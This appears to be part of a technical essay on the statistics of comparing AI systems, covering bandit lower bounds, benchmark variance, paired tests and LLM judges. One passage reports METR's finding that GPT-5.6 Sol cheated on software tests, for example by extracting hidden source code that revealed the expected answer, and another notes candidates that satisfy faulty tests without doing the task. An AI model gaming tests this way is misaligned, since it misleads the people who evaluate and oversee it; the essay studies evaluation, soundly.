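For pass/fail scores, the direction of the comparison matters. If a system's true success rate is 90%, each run gives on average 0.089 nats of evidence against a rate of 73%. The probability that the same system scores only 73% over n runs by chance shrinks roughly as exp(−0.115n).

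### Fixed budget against fixed confidence

For normal scores with fixed variances, the KL divergence is the same in both directions, so the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence settings have equal complexity. For pass/fail scores, Kaufmann and colleagues show that the fixed-budget complexity is strictly lower. With success rates of 90% and 50%, it is 8.9 runs, compared with at least 9.8 under fixed confidence. With success rates of 53% and 50%, the two complexities differ by less than 0.1%, so the choice of setting hardly matters for the small gaps that take the most runs to confirm.

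The equality for normal scores is surprising given classical results on sequential testing. If the two means are known and only their order is in doubt, Wald's test needs on average a quarter as many runs as a fixed-size test. This advantage disappears when the means are unknown. Kaufmann and colleagues found in simulations that fixed-confidence procedures usually needed about twice as many runs on average as a fixed-size test with the same actual error rate. They relate this to the stricter requirement that a fixed-confidence procedure meet its error guarantee for every pair of systems.

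That comparison makes the fixed budget look better in one respect than it would in practice. The simulations started from a known gap, so the experimenters could see which error rate each number of runs gave. A developer testing a new candidate doesn't know the gap. A fixed-confidence procedure stops early if the gap is large and continues if it is small. A test of fixed size uses the same number of runs either way, and as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, no one can predict its reliability without some prior knowledge of the difficulty.

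### Why an adaptive split does not beat an equal one

For each pair of systems, one particular split of the runs achieves the lowest error rate in the theorem, but for pass/fail scores that split depends on the unknown success rates. With rates of 90% and 50%, about 46% of the runs should go to the better system, and an equal split needs less than 1% more runs to do as well. The difference can be larger when one system almost never fails. With rates of 99.9% and 50%, the ideal split would save about 14% of the runs, although a small test is enough to tell those two systems apart.

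A tester could start with equal numbers of runs and learn the right split during the test by adjusting as scores come in. Kaufmann and colleagues did not know whether any such procedure could attain the best rate on every pair. In *Open Problem* (2023), Qin asked the weaker question of whether any procedure is at least as good as equal sampling on all pairs and better on some.

For pass/fail scores, two papers showed that the answer to these questions is no. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, proved that for every procedure there is a pair of success rates on which some fixed split does strictly better. In this sense, the fixed-budget problem has no single complexity, meaning a lower bound that one procedure attains on every pair. The κ of each pair is the performance of a developer who already knows the ideal split for that pair.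 Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, then proved that any procedure, adaptive or not, with a better error rate than equal sampling on one pair must have a worse one on another.

Suppose two systems have true success rates of 90% and 50%. In a long test with equal sampling, the most likely way for the worse system to finish ahead is for both systems, by luck, to succeed about 75% of the time throughout. An adaptive procedure given those results would split its runs as it would for a real near tie at 75%. It would not use the split that suits 90% and 50% when that split is needed, because the observed scores would not reveal the true rates.

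How a procedure divides its runs between nearly tied systems therefore limits its error rate on every pair. If it divides them equally, it can do no better than equal sampling on any pair. For any procedure that gives one system more runs in near ties at some success rate, Wang and colleagues construct a pair of systems whose results look like that near tie when an error occurs, and for which the uneven split is worse than an equal one.

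Fixed-confidence procedures avoid this problem. One of them, Track-and-Stop, adjusts its split of runs as scores come in and matches the fixed-confidence lower bound on every problem as δ goes to zero. It is judged by its average number of runs under the true rates, which the scores usually reveal.

These results concern pass/fail scores in the limit of many runs. If the scores are normal with known but different variances, running each system in proportion to its standard deviation is optimal for every pair of systems, because this split does not depend on the means. When the variances are unknown, *Optimal Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (Kato, Ariu and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating them during the test and dividing the runs in proportion to the estimated standard deviations is optimal in the limit of a large budget and a small gap between the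 means. This could help a developer who compares running times, which may vary far more for one version than for the other. For pass/fail benchmarks, it is hard to do better than running both systems equally often.

### More than two systems

With several candidates, equal sampling can waste many runs on systems that are clearly worse than the others. *Successive rejects*, which Audibert, Bubeck and Munos introduced in 2010, drops candidates one at a time. Suppose a developer has four systems and 1,900 runs. The procedure runs each system 300 times and drops the one with the lowest score. It runs each of the remaining three another 100 times and again drops the lowest. It then runs the last two another 200 times each and selects the one with the higher score. These two get 600 runs each in total, compared with 475 under equal sampling.

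In general, with K systems and T runs, the procedure drops a system whenever each of the j systems still in the test has had

$$\frac{T}{j\,\overline{\log}K}\quad\text{runs, where}\quad \overline{\log}K=\frac12+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K.$$

This schedule can be used without knowing the gaps. With ten systems, each of the two finalists gets about 21% of the budget, compared with 10% under equal sampling. If the best system has one close rival and the other eight are far behind, this roughly halves the number of runs needed to reach a given small probability of choosing the wrong system.

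The usual measure of difficulty for K systems is H, the sum of 1/Δ² over all the inferior ones, where Δ is each system's gap to the best. Under fixed confidence, a procedure that doesn't know H still needs only on the order of H log(1/δ) runs when δ is small. Many researchers expected the same of a fixed budget, which would mean an error probability of about exp(−T/H). Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, disproved this. When the difficulty is unknown, they show, every procedure faces at least one problem where its error is no better than about

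$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T}{H\log K}\Big),$$

apart from constants. The number of runs for a given error therefore grows by a factor of order log K. Successive rejects has a guarantee of the same order on the hardest problems, so no procedure can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. A developer who knows a good upper limit on H can avoid the penalty by using a procedure tuned to it.

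The logarithm arises because a single budget has to cover many possible scenarios. In a version of the argument that Degenne gives for normal scores, the second system lies two steps below the leader, the third lies three steps below, and so on down to the Kth. Each of these systems also has an alternative scenario in which it lies the same distance above the old leader instead. The scenario in which system j wins gets easier as j grows, because the winner is further ahead of every other system. Its difficulty H is roughly proportional to 1/j, so for the error probability to be exp(−T/H), the exponent would have to grow in proportion to j.

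An error can occur in that world if system j's scores happen to look as they do in the original world. Each run of system j adds an amount proportional to j² to the exponent, so the procedure must give system j a share of the budget proportional to 1/j. Scores that look like those of the original world don't show which of the other worlds might be the real one, so the procedure must set aside all these shares at once. The shares can only add up to one, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K grows like log K, so in at least one world the exponent must fall short by a factor of order log K.

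Carpentier and Locatelli state their theorem for every procedure. According to Degenne, it covers only procedures that recommend the system with the highest observed mean, and so excludes successive rejects, which may already have dropped that system. For normal scores, Degenne proves without this restriction that for every procedure there is some problem on which it needs at least (3/80) log K times as many runs as the best fixed split.

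That multiple exceeds one only when K is above about 400 billion. The constants in Carpentier and Locatelli's theorem are even looser, with a factor of 400 in the exponent. The theorems therefore establish how the multiple grows as systems are added, but they don't prove that a developer comparing 20 systems would need any extra runs.

Successive rejects can also do worse than equal sampling. Wang and colleagues derived the exact long-run error rate of successive rejects and found a simple example in which three systems succeed 50%, 30% and 30% of the time. The main risk is that the best system comes last in the first round and is eliminated. By then, successive rejects has given each system only a quarter of the runs, while equal sampling gives each a third. For the same small error probability, successive rejects needs about 1% more runs than equal sampling here.

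## What one measurement of an AI system contains

The bounds represent noise as a single number, σ². For a pass/fail task, σ² depends only on the success rate, so a developer can calculate it without knowing why the results vary. But the causes of the variation affect how the developer should allocate runs. Repeating each task averages out random variation between attempts. It does not correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, a faulty grader or a test machine with too little memory.

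### Variation between tasks and between attempts

A system can score very differently on two attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Some tasks are also harder than others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) separates these two kinds of variation by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a large, unseen collection of similar tasks.

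Suppose one could find the system's long-run average score on each task. The variance of these averages from task to task is the *between-task variance*, B. The variance of repeated attempts at a single task, averaged over tasks, is the *within-task variance*, W. With n tasks and m runs of each, the mean score has variance

$$\frac{B+W/m}{n}.$$

If B = 0.10 and W = 0.15, they add up to 0.25, the variance of a single result from a system that succeeds half the time. One run per task gives a variance of 0.25/n, and ten runs per task give 0.115/n. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the variance by about half, and no number of repeats brings it below 0.10/n. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points with one run each, 1.5 with ten, and 1.4 with infinitely many. If the developer could find 5,000 different tasks, running each once would take as many runs as ten each on 500 tasks, but would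 reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

Many benchmarks are small. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes one component of the index as 66 pass/fail tasks with three attempts at each. With the same B and W, the standard error of its score would be 4.8 points, and unlimited attempts at each task would lower it only to 3.9.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. The mathematics benchmark MGSM contains each problem in many languages, and a model that fails a problem in English will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for such groups, the standard error for Anthropic models on MGSM was 1.9 times as large as the formula gives. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, it was three times as large, as if the benchmark had a ninth as many questions. Coding tasks from the same software project may be related in the same way.

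### Better on these tasks, or on tasks of this kind

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with no randomness in either model's answers. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but another 100 of the same kind could easily reverse the order, because the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 5.

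If the system will only ever be asked those 100 questions, B is the right choice. Usually, though, the benchmark represents work the system has not yet seen, so the between-task variance matters too. Repeating the benchmark can't reveal that variance.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The standard deviation of each configuration's benchmark score across repeats was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing about the agent had changed.

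At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 passes through the benchmark for each agent, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes each, or 36,000 runs for two agents. Every pass uses the same 500 tasks, so even 36 passes per agent can only establish which agent is better on those tasks.

These results also give a rough split of the variance. The agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, so the variance of a single run is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so W = 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11, and B is the remaining 0.11 or so. For the stronger Devstral-2, with a mean of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, W is about 0.06 and B about 0.17. Ten repeats determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so these values of W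 could be off by half.

A developer who keeps the result for every task can estimate W much more precisely by calculating the variance within each task and averaging. In Wang's example, with 100 tasks, five repeats and a 50% chance of success on every task, this estimate has a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the five overall scores. The advantage is unusually large at 50%, but keeping the task-level results requires no extra runs.

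Some benchmarks have far noisier scores. *AgentSWE* (2026) includes repeated evaluations of the same starting agent, four on one benchmark and five on each of four others. The standard deviations of the scores range from 4.5 on τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench. These figures are very uncertain, because with five measurements, a 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

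### Why setting the temperature to zero does not help

A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). At zero it should always pick the most probable token, so every run should be identical. But in experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores varied at least as much at zero as at the usual settings. Runs can differ because rounding errors depend on how the hardware splits up the computation and on which requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

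A model attempted a task in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature zero. It produced the same 93 tokens in both runs, then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one and "check" the source in the other. As a result, it looked in different places, and only one run succeeded.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature for a different reason. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. If the model were fully deterministic at temperature zero, it would always give its more probable answer, so each chance would become 0 or 1. W would fall to zero, but B would rise to 1/4. The total variance of a single run would be 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero, repeating the run could no longer reduce it.

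Lowering the temperature can also change how good the system is. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview with their own simple agent software, it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature one and 20.4% at zero.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose the current system solves 300 of 500 tasks and the candidate solves 320 of the same 500. The 95% intervals for their success rates are 55.7–64.3% and 59.8–68.2%. The overlap between these intervals does not mean that the systems are equally good, or even that the test found no difference.

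Each interval allows for an unusually easy or hard set of tasks, but that luck largely cancels when both systems attempt the same ones. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference subtracts the shared part:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n},$$

where s is a system's score from one run on a task and x is its long-run average score on that task.

If the candidate alone solved 30 of the tasks and the current system alone solved 10, the standard error of the difference is 1.25 points. The interval for the improvement is then 1.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes zero. If those numbers were 120 and 100, the interval would be −1.8 to 9.8 points. The two systems' separate intervals are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the interval for the improvement excludes zero. The interval from −1.8 to 9.8 does not show that the systems are equal,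 because it also includes large improvements.

For closely related systems, nearly all the between-task variance may cancel in the difference between their scores. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two series of checkpoints that started from the same model. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error of the difference as the randomness between runs did. At that ratio, ten repeats would cut the variance of the difference by 88%, even for a claim about new tasks of the same kind. A self-modifying agent and its slightly edited successor may be similar enough for the same to hold.

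### Errors from graders and machines

A grader that makes random mistakes moves the two systems' scores closer together. If it passes 5% of failed attempts and fails 5% of successful ones, true success rates of 50% and 53% are measured as 50% and 52.7%. The gap shrinks by a tenth, and confirming it takes about 23% more runs.

Other grading errors recur on every attempt. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If no system could pass the broken tasks, every gap between systems' scores would shrink by 30%, and comparing systems that solve about half of the sound tasks would take nearly twice as many runs. It would be worse if the candidate learned to satisfy a faulty test without doing the task, because more runs would then only make the developer more confident in an improvement that isn't real.

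Even when a person or another language model grades an AI system, most of the variation between repeats can come from whether the system finishes the job rather than from the grader's judgments. The benchmark in *AgentLens* (2026) combines judges' scores with formal checks of whether the agent finished the job. Over five repeats of one configuration, the overall index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and the formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance. The agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

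The computing environment can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes experiments in which the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than under the strictest setting, where the test software killed a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources.

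Fewer crashes explain only part of this. When Anthropic tripled the allowance, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, with no clear change in the success rate. When it removed the limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each.

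An effect like this shifts every run in a test session, so adding tasks doesn't reduce its variance. Suppose each session shifts the whole score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer tests the candidate today and compares its score with the current system's score from last month, the difference has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, even with a million tasks. Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though they have not measured the effect formally.

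Running both systems side by side removes the part of the shift that affects them equally, but some of the shift may affect them differently. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematical code themselves and need much less memory. If a candidate differs from the current system in this way, the memory limit may determine which of them wins.

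### A frozen model or a training procedure

The measurements described so far test a finished system. When the modification is to a training procedure, the random seed adds another source of noise, because running the same procedure twice with different seeds produces two different models.

Wu and colleagues distinguish between adopting a frozen checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a trained model, and adopting the procedure that produced it. To test a checkpoint, a developer can compare its scores with the current model's on newly drawn tasks. To test a procedure, the developer has to train new models. One observation is the difference in score between a model freshly trained by the new procedure and one freshly trained by the current procedure. Evidence that a checkpoint is better does not show that its training procedure will produce better models in future.

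Wang compared models that differed only in their training seeds. On NQ, a set of factual questions, more pairs of models differed significantly than chance would produce, so some of the models really were better than others at such questions. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, fewer pairs differed significantly than expected.

A good training seed can improve a model's answers to many questions at once, so adding questions does not average out the noise from the seed. Suppose the seed alone makes a model's true success rate vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the new procedure is 1 point better on average. If the success rates are normally distributed, the bound of 8σ²/Δ² log(1/(2.4δ)) requires at least 17 complete training runs on average for δ = 0.05, even if unlimited testing could measure each trained model's success rate exactly.

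*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) suggests that a standard deviation around this size is plausible. Three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, each on 24 A100 processors, produced average scores with a spread of about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. The runs differed in when the researchers saved the model, and one used a different learning rate. Three runs are also very few, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even two sets of five seeds from the same algorithm can look as if they came from different algorithms.

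A self-improving system that trains one new model and deploys it only needs to test that model, but if it will use a new training procedure for all its successors, it needs to test the procedure.

### When each task is expensive

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. This requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A success rate measured on five tasks has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points.

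The intervals are correspondingly wide. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). It estimated 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours (METR 2026). If two models had independent estimates with intervals this wide, a twofold difference in their true horizons would be less than one standard error.

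The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on how METR scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World. METR considered none of these figures robust. The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both higher estimates because it covers only the statistical uncertainty under one scoring rule.

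More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but they are expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars, or more than $20,000 a task before any AI system attempts it. When preparing a task costs c times as much as a run, the variance formula implies that the cheapest design runs each task about √(cW/B) times. If a run costs $200, c is about 100, and with W = 0.15 and B = 0.10 each task should get about 12 runs.

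METR has since changed its tests. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used just five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Such a task shows what current models can't do, but it doesn't show which model is better if they all get the lowest score.

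### Scores with no limit

Pass/fail scores can't be extremely large or small, but other measurements can. For example, a developer might want to know whether a candidate finishes tasks faster or costs less to run. Running times can be extremely large because a program occasionally hangs for days.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, proved that no useful test of a mean exists without some limit on extreme values. If a test wrongly accepts a candidate at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, it can do no better than accepting 5% of candidates at random. It will accept a candidate that really is better at most 5% of the time, however large the improvement and however many runs the developer makes.

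The proof is short. Take a candidate that saves one second on every task. Now imagine a rival that behaves identically except that, with a tiny probability ε, it hangs for so long that it is slower on average. In n runs, the chance of never seeing the rival hang is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and when it doesn't hang, its results look exactly like the good candidate's. The test therefore accepts the rival with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ times its probability of accepting the good candidate. Since it may accept the rival at most 5% of the time,

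$$P(\text{accept the good candidate})\;\le\;\frac{0.05}{(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

For any n, a small enough ε brings the right-hand side as close to 0.05 as we like, and a long enough hang compensates for the small ε. For example, a rival that hangs once in a billion tasks, for two billion seconds (63 years), is on average one second slower than the current system. A million runs would include no hang 99.9% of the time.

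Limits on the score prevent this. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a rare failure can cancel an average gain of one point only if it happens in at least one run in a hundred, so it will soon appear in a test. Wu and colleagues give a fixed-size test that is valid for any scores in this range. With about 180,000 pairs of runs, or 360,000 runs in total, it can detect a one-point gain with 80% probability at a 5% error level. This is nearly six times the 62,000 runs of the textbook recipe. For pass/fail scores, the extra runs are unnecessary because the recipe's normal approximation is very good in tests of this size.

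A known upper bound on the variance also works. To cancel an average gain of Δ, a failure with probability ε must worsen the score by about Δ/ε, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If the variance is at most v, then ε must be at least about Δ²/v, and the failure will probably appear within a few times v/Δ² runs. One valid method is to divide the runs into groups, average each group and take the median of the averages, so that an extreme score can distort only its own group's average. The number of runs needed then grows as (v/Δ²) log(1/δ), as it does for normal scores, though with a larger constant. The developer has to know v, because knowing only that the variance is finite doesn't rule out the rival that hangs for 63 years, whose variance is also finite.

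A weaker limit requires more runs. If the developer can limit only the average of the absolute score raised to the power 1.5, rather than the average of its square, the same argument gives a number of runs that grows as the inverse cube of the gap.

Developers often stop each run after a set time, such as an hour. Wu and colleagues warn that capping the scores changes which mean is being tested. The capped time is the right measure if the system will also stop after an hour in actual use. Otherwise, a candidate can be faster in the test but slower on average in use.

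## Getting the same answer from fewer runs

The figure of 42,400 runs for a one-point gap applies when every run is an independent draw, nobody has measured either system before, and a trusted grader scores every run. A developer who relaxes one of these conditions can often reach the same conclusion with fewer runs or fewer trusted grades.

### Running both systems on the same tasks

Suppose the developer draws tasks at random and gives each to both systems. A task that both solve, or both fail, favors neither. The *disagreement rate*, d, is the share of tasks on which exactly one system succeeds. The candidate alone succeeds on a share (d + Δ)/2 of the tasks and the current system alone on (d − Δ)/2, since these shares add up to d and differ by Δ. With d = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the candidate alone succeeds on 5.5% of the tasks and the current system alone on 4.5%.

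The earlier lower-bound argument still works if one observation is now a task attempted by both systems. In the nearest reversed world, the systems disagree just as often, but the candidate wins very slightly less than half of the disagreements. Tasks on which they agree are equally probable in both worlds and add nothing to the evidence. Each disagreement is like the toss of a coin that favors the candidate with probability ½ + Δ/(2d) in the true world and ½ in the reversed one, which gives a KL divergence of about Δ²/(2d²). Only a share d of the tasks produces a disagreement, so the average evidence per task is Δ²/(2d), and

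$$\mathbb{E}[\text{tasks}]\;\ge\;\frac{2d}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

For d = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 4,240 tasks, or 8,480 runs, a fifth of the 42,400 needed without pairing. Pairing reduces the runs needed by the textbook recipe with 80% power by the same factor, from 62,000 to about 12,400. In general, pairing divides the number of runs by 2σ²/d. Two unrelated systems that each succeed half the time disagree on half the tasks, so pairing them saves no runs.

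The sign test is a simple test that uses only the disagreements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which changes a self-improving agent may keep. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the test calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well. In the earlier example of two systems that solved 300 and 320 of the same 500 tasks, a fair coin would do at least as well as 30 wins and 10 losses about 0.1% of the time, and at least as well as 120 wins and 100 losses about 10% of the time. Sun and colleagues find that the smallest gap their test can reliably detect with n tasks is √(2d log(2/δ)/n). Solving for n gives 2d/Δ² again, with a somewhat larger logarithm, partly because they reserve half the error level for a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

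Even two identical copies of an agent disagree on some tasks, which limits how small d can be. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, two runs of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, this is 2W, where W is the within-task variance. The rough estimates of W from SWE-bench Verified imply disagreement rates of about 0.22 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.12 for Devstral-2, so a rate of 0.1 is optimistic for agents like these. Pairing would cut the number of runs by a factor of about 2 for a small edit to DeepSWE-preview and nearly 4 for a small edit to Devstral-2.

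Even so, the saving matters on a benchmark of ordinary size. If both systems run the same 500 tasks and d = 0.12, the higher scorer will be the worse system at most 5% of the time when the true gap is above about 2.5 points. With independent runs, the gap would have to be above 5.2 points.

### Why pairing does not break the bound

Kaufmann and colleagues' bound covers procedures that receive one independent score at a time. In these procedures, one system's failure on a task doesn't show whether the other system would have failed on it too. A paired test runs both systems on each task, so it uses information that is unavailable under the theorem's assumptions.

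Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023), in *Covariance adaptive best arm identification*, work out the theory for this kind of sampling, where the experimenter can query several arms at once and see their joint result. They note that the usual lower bounds do not hold in this setting. In their example, one arm gives normal scores with variance 1, and the other gives the same score plus a random bonus with mean ε and standard deviation ε. If the experimenter queries only one arm per round, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². Querying both together reveals the difference between their scores, which has the same signal-to-noise ratio however small ε is, so the number of samples needed does not depend on ε.

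Pass/fail scores do not allow this. Two systems with a gap of Δ must disagree on at least a share Δ of the tasks, so the variance V of the difference between their scores is at least Δ − Δ². Saad and colleagues prove that, for the least favorable systems with given means and a given limit on V, the number of runs must be at least on the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{V}{\Delta^2},\,\frac{1}{\Delta}\right\}\log\frac1\delta.$$

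Their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this without knowing V beforehand. It estimates the variance of each pairwise difference from the scores as they arrive and drops an arm once another is clearly ahead.

With more than two arms, the algorithm can also eliminate an arm with few samples by comparing it with another arm that is not the best. For example, a developer might test two edits of the same agent against an unrelated agent that is better than both. The two edits succeed and fail on nearly the same tasks, so a few runs show which is worse. Only the better edit then needs the long comparison with the unrelated agent. To guarantee this saving, the algorithm keeps running an eliminated arm for a while, in case it helps to eliminate others. In simulations, though, a version that dropped eliminated arms at once needed fewer samples.

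### When the current system is already well measured

A developer may have run the current system so often that its mean score is practically certain. A reversed world can then change only the candidate, which has to fall by the full gap instead of half of it. Each run of the candidate supplies four times as much evidence, and the current system needs no runs at all, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{runs of the candidate}]\;\ge\;\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

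For a one-percentage-point gap at a 50% success rate, this is 10,600 runs, a quarter of 42,400. The inequality is one step in a proof by Kaufmann and colleagues, who change one arm at a time and keep the others fixed.

The record has to be long. If the developer has N₀ earlier runs of the current system, the uncertainty in its mean raises the requirement for the candidate to

$$\frac{10{,}600}{1-10{,}600/N_0}.$$

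With 106,000 earlier runs of the current system, the candidate needs about 11,800 runs. With 21,200 earlier runs it needs 21,200, the same as in an ordinary comparison, and with 10,600 or fewer, no number of candidate runs is enough. The saving is therefore most useful to a developer who tests many candidates against one current system and can reuse that system's runs each time. It is less useful when the current system changes often. A newly accepted candidate already has runs on record, but their scores are biased upward because the candidate was accepted partly for scoring well on them.

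The tasks and the test environment must also be the same as when the developer measured the current system. Otherwise, a change such as the extra memory in Anthropic's experiments can make a worse candidate look better, so the developer has to run both systems side by side.

A long record on a fixed set of tasks can be combined with pairing. If the developer knows the current system's success rate on *each task*, the predictable difference between easy and hard tasks cancels out, and the number of candidate runs required for a small edit falls to about (2W/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)). With W = 0.05, corresponding to d = 0.1, that is 2,120 runs.

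### Dividing the runs unequally

When one system's scores are noisier than the other's, an equal split costs more than a split in proportion to the standard deviations. Kaufmann and colleagues give the ratio of the two costs as

$$\frac{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2}.$$

Splitting runs equally between the two systems takes between 1 and 2 times as many runs as the best split, and the ratio approaches 2 only when one system has almost no noise. If the standard deviation of running times is three times as large for the candidate as for the current system, the ratio is 1.25, so the best split saves a fifth of the runs. For pass/fail scores, the saving is usually negligible. Pairing requires an equal split because both systems must run on every task, but for two similar versions of an agent, it nearly always saves more runs than an unequal split.

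### Cheaper grades

Automatic tests can grade code at almost no cost. Grading a legal memo or a research plan may require an expert, who can cost far more than the run. Developers often ask a language model to judge such work instead.

The judge's errors may not cancel out in a comparison. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can completely reverse the order of the systems. Suppose an old model's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key for newer models, each of which is right wherever the old one is and also corrects some of its mistakes. Every correction then counts as an error, so the best new model gets the lowest score. A self-improving system that used its current version to grade its successors would be close to this case. In a less artificial example, Llama 3 70B, which has 79% accuracy on the multiple-choice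 test MMLU, supplied the key for ten leading models, and the resulting ranking was far from correct.

High agreement with trusted grades is a weak safeguard against ranking two systems wrongly. A judge that agrees with the trusted grade on a share r of each system's outputs can still overstate or understate each system's score by as much as 1 − r. The two errors can go in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees the right order for a one-point gap only if it is above 99.5% for both systems.

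The standard remedy is to buy some trusted grades and use them to correct the judge. For example, the judge might pass 60% of a large batch of outputs. On another 500 outputs, which experts also grade, the judge passes 58% and the experts 52%. The judge is about 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 54%. A refined version of this method weights the judge's scores by how informative they are. Dorner and colleagues show that for pass/fail grades no unbiased method has a smaller variance, unless it models how the grades depend on the individual task. Even with unlimited judge scores, the refined method reduces the number of trusted grades by a factor of at most

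$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grade and the trusted one.

Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds. The saving is then at most a factor of two. To see why, suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time and a judge catches every failure but also wrongly fails another 10% of the outputs. Half of the judge's failing grades are mistakes, but someone still has to find that out. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the saving is a factor of 1.8.

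This requires fewer expert grades but more runs, because the judge needs outputs to grade. With ρ² = 0.5 and expert grades on a tenth of the outputs, the developer needs 45% fewer expert grades but 5.5 times as many runs. This is cheaper than using no judge only if an expert grade costs more than ten times as much as a run.

Dorner and colleagues tested judges that gave pass/fail grades on MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons. They found savings factors below two in every case but one, in which leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit loosens if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system could in principle save a factor of 20. The theorem also concerns the score of a single system. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the true and judged differences, so the cap of one half does not necessarily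 apply.

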